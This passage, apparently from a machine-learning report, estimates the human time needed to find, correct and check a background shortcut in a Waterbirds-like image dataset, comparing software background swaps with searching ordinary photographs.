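Finding, correcting and checking are measured in different units, but they can all be converted to time and added up. Suppose a dataset with the same proportions as Waterbirds has a single background shortcut, and that it takes 30 seconds to outline a bird, 10 to audit an edit and 3 to look at a photograph. The time for finding the shortcut comes from Neuhaus and colleagues' inspection of ImageNet, and the number of outlines, 287, matches the number of masks in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

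| Work | If software can swap backgrounds | With ordinary photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Inspect 31 components: 2.5 minutes | Inspect 31 components: 2.5 minutes |
| Correcting | Outline 287 birds, audit 50 edits: 152 minutes | Look through 600 pictures for 7 waterbirds on land: 30 minutes |
| Checking | Audit 50 new edits while software runs 299 swaps: 8 minutes | Look through 25,600 pictures for 299 waterbirds on land: 1,280 minutes |
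| Total | 2.7 hours | 21.9 hours |

With ordinary photographs, checking accounts for more than 97% of the time. How much time swapping backgrounds saves depends on how quickly people can outline the birds. At five minutes per bird, the outlines alone would take 24 hours.

The swaps and the real photographs also provide different evidence. Passing all 299 swaps would support the claim that the background changes fewer than 1% of the answers. A model as good as the best one in the swap tests would probably fail four or five, which would only support a limit of 3% to 3.5%. The 299 real photographs would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 3.4 points, but they wouldn't show whether the background caused the errors.

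The gap widens with more shortcuts. If there are four, and software can vary them all using the same outlines, the first budget rises to about 3.7 hours. If each of the four independently agrees with the label 95% of the time, finding 299 ordinary photographs in which all four are wrong would require looking through about 48 million.
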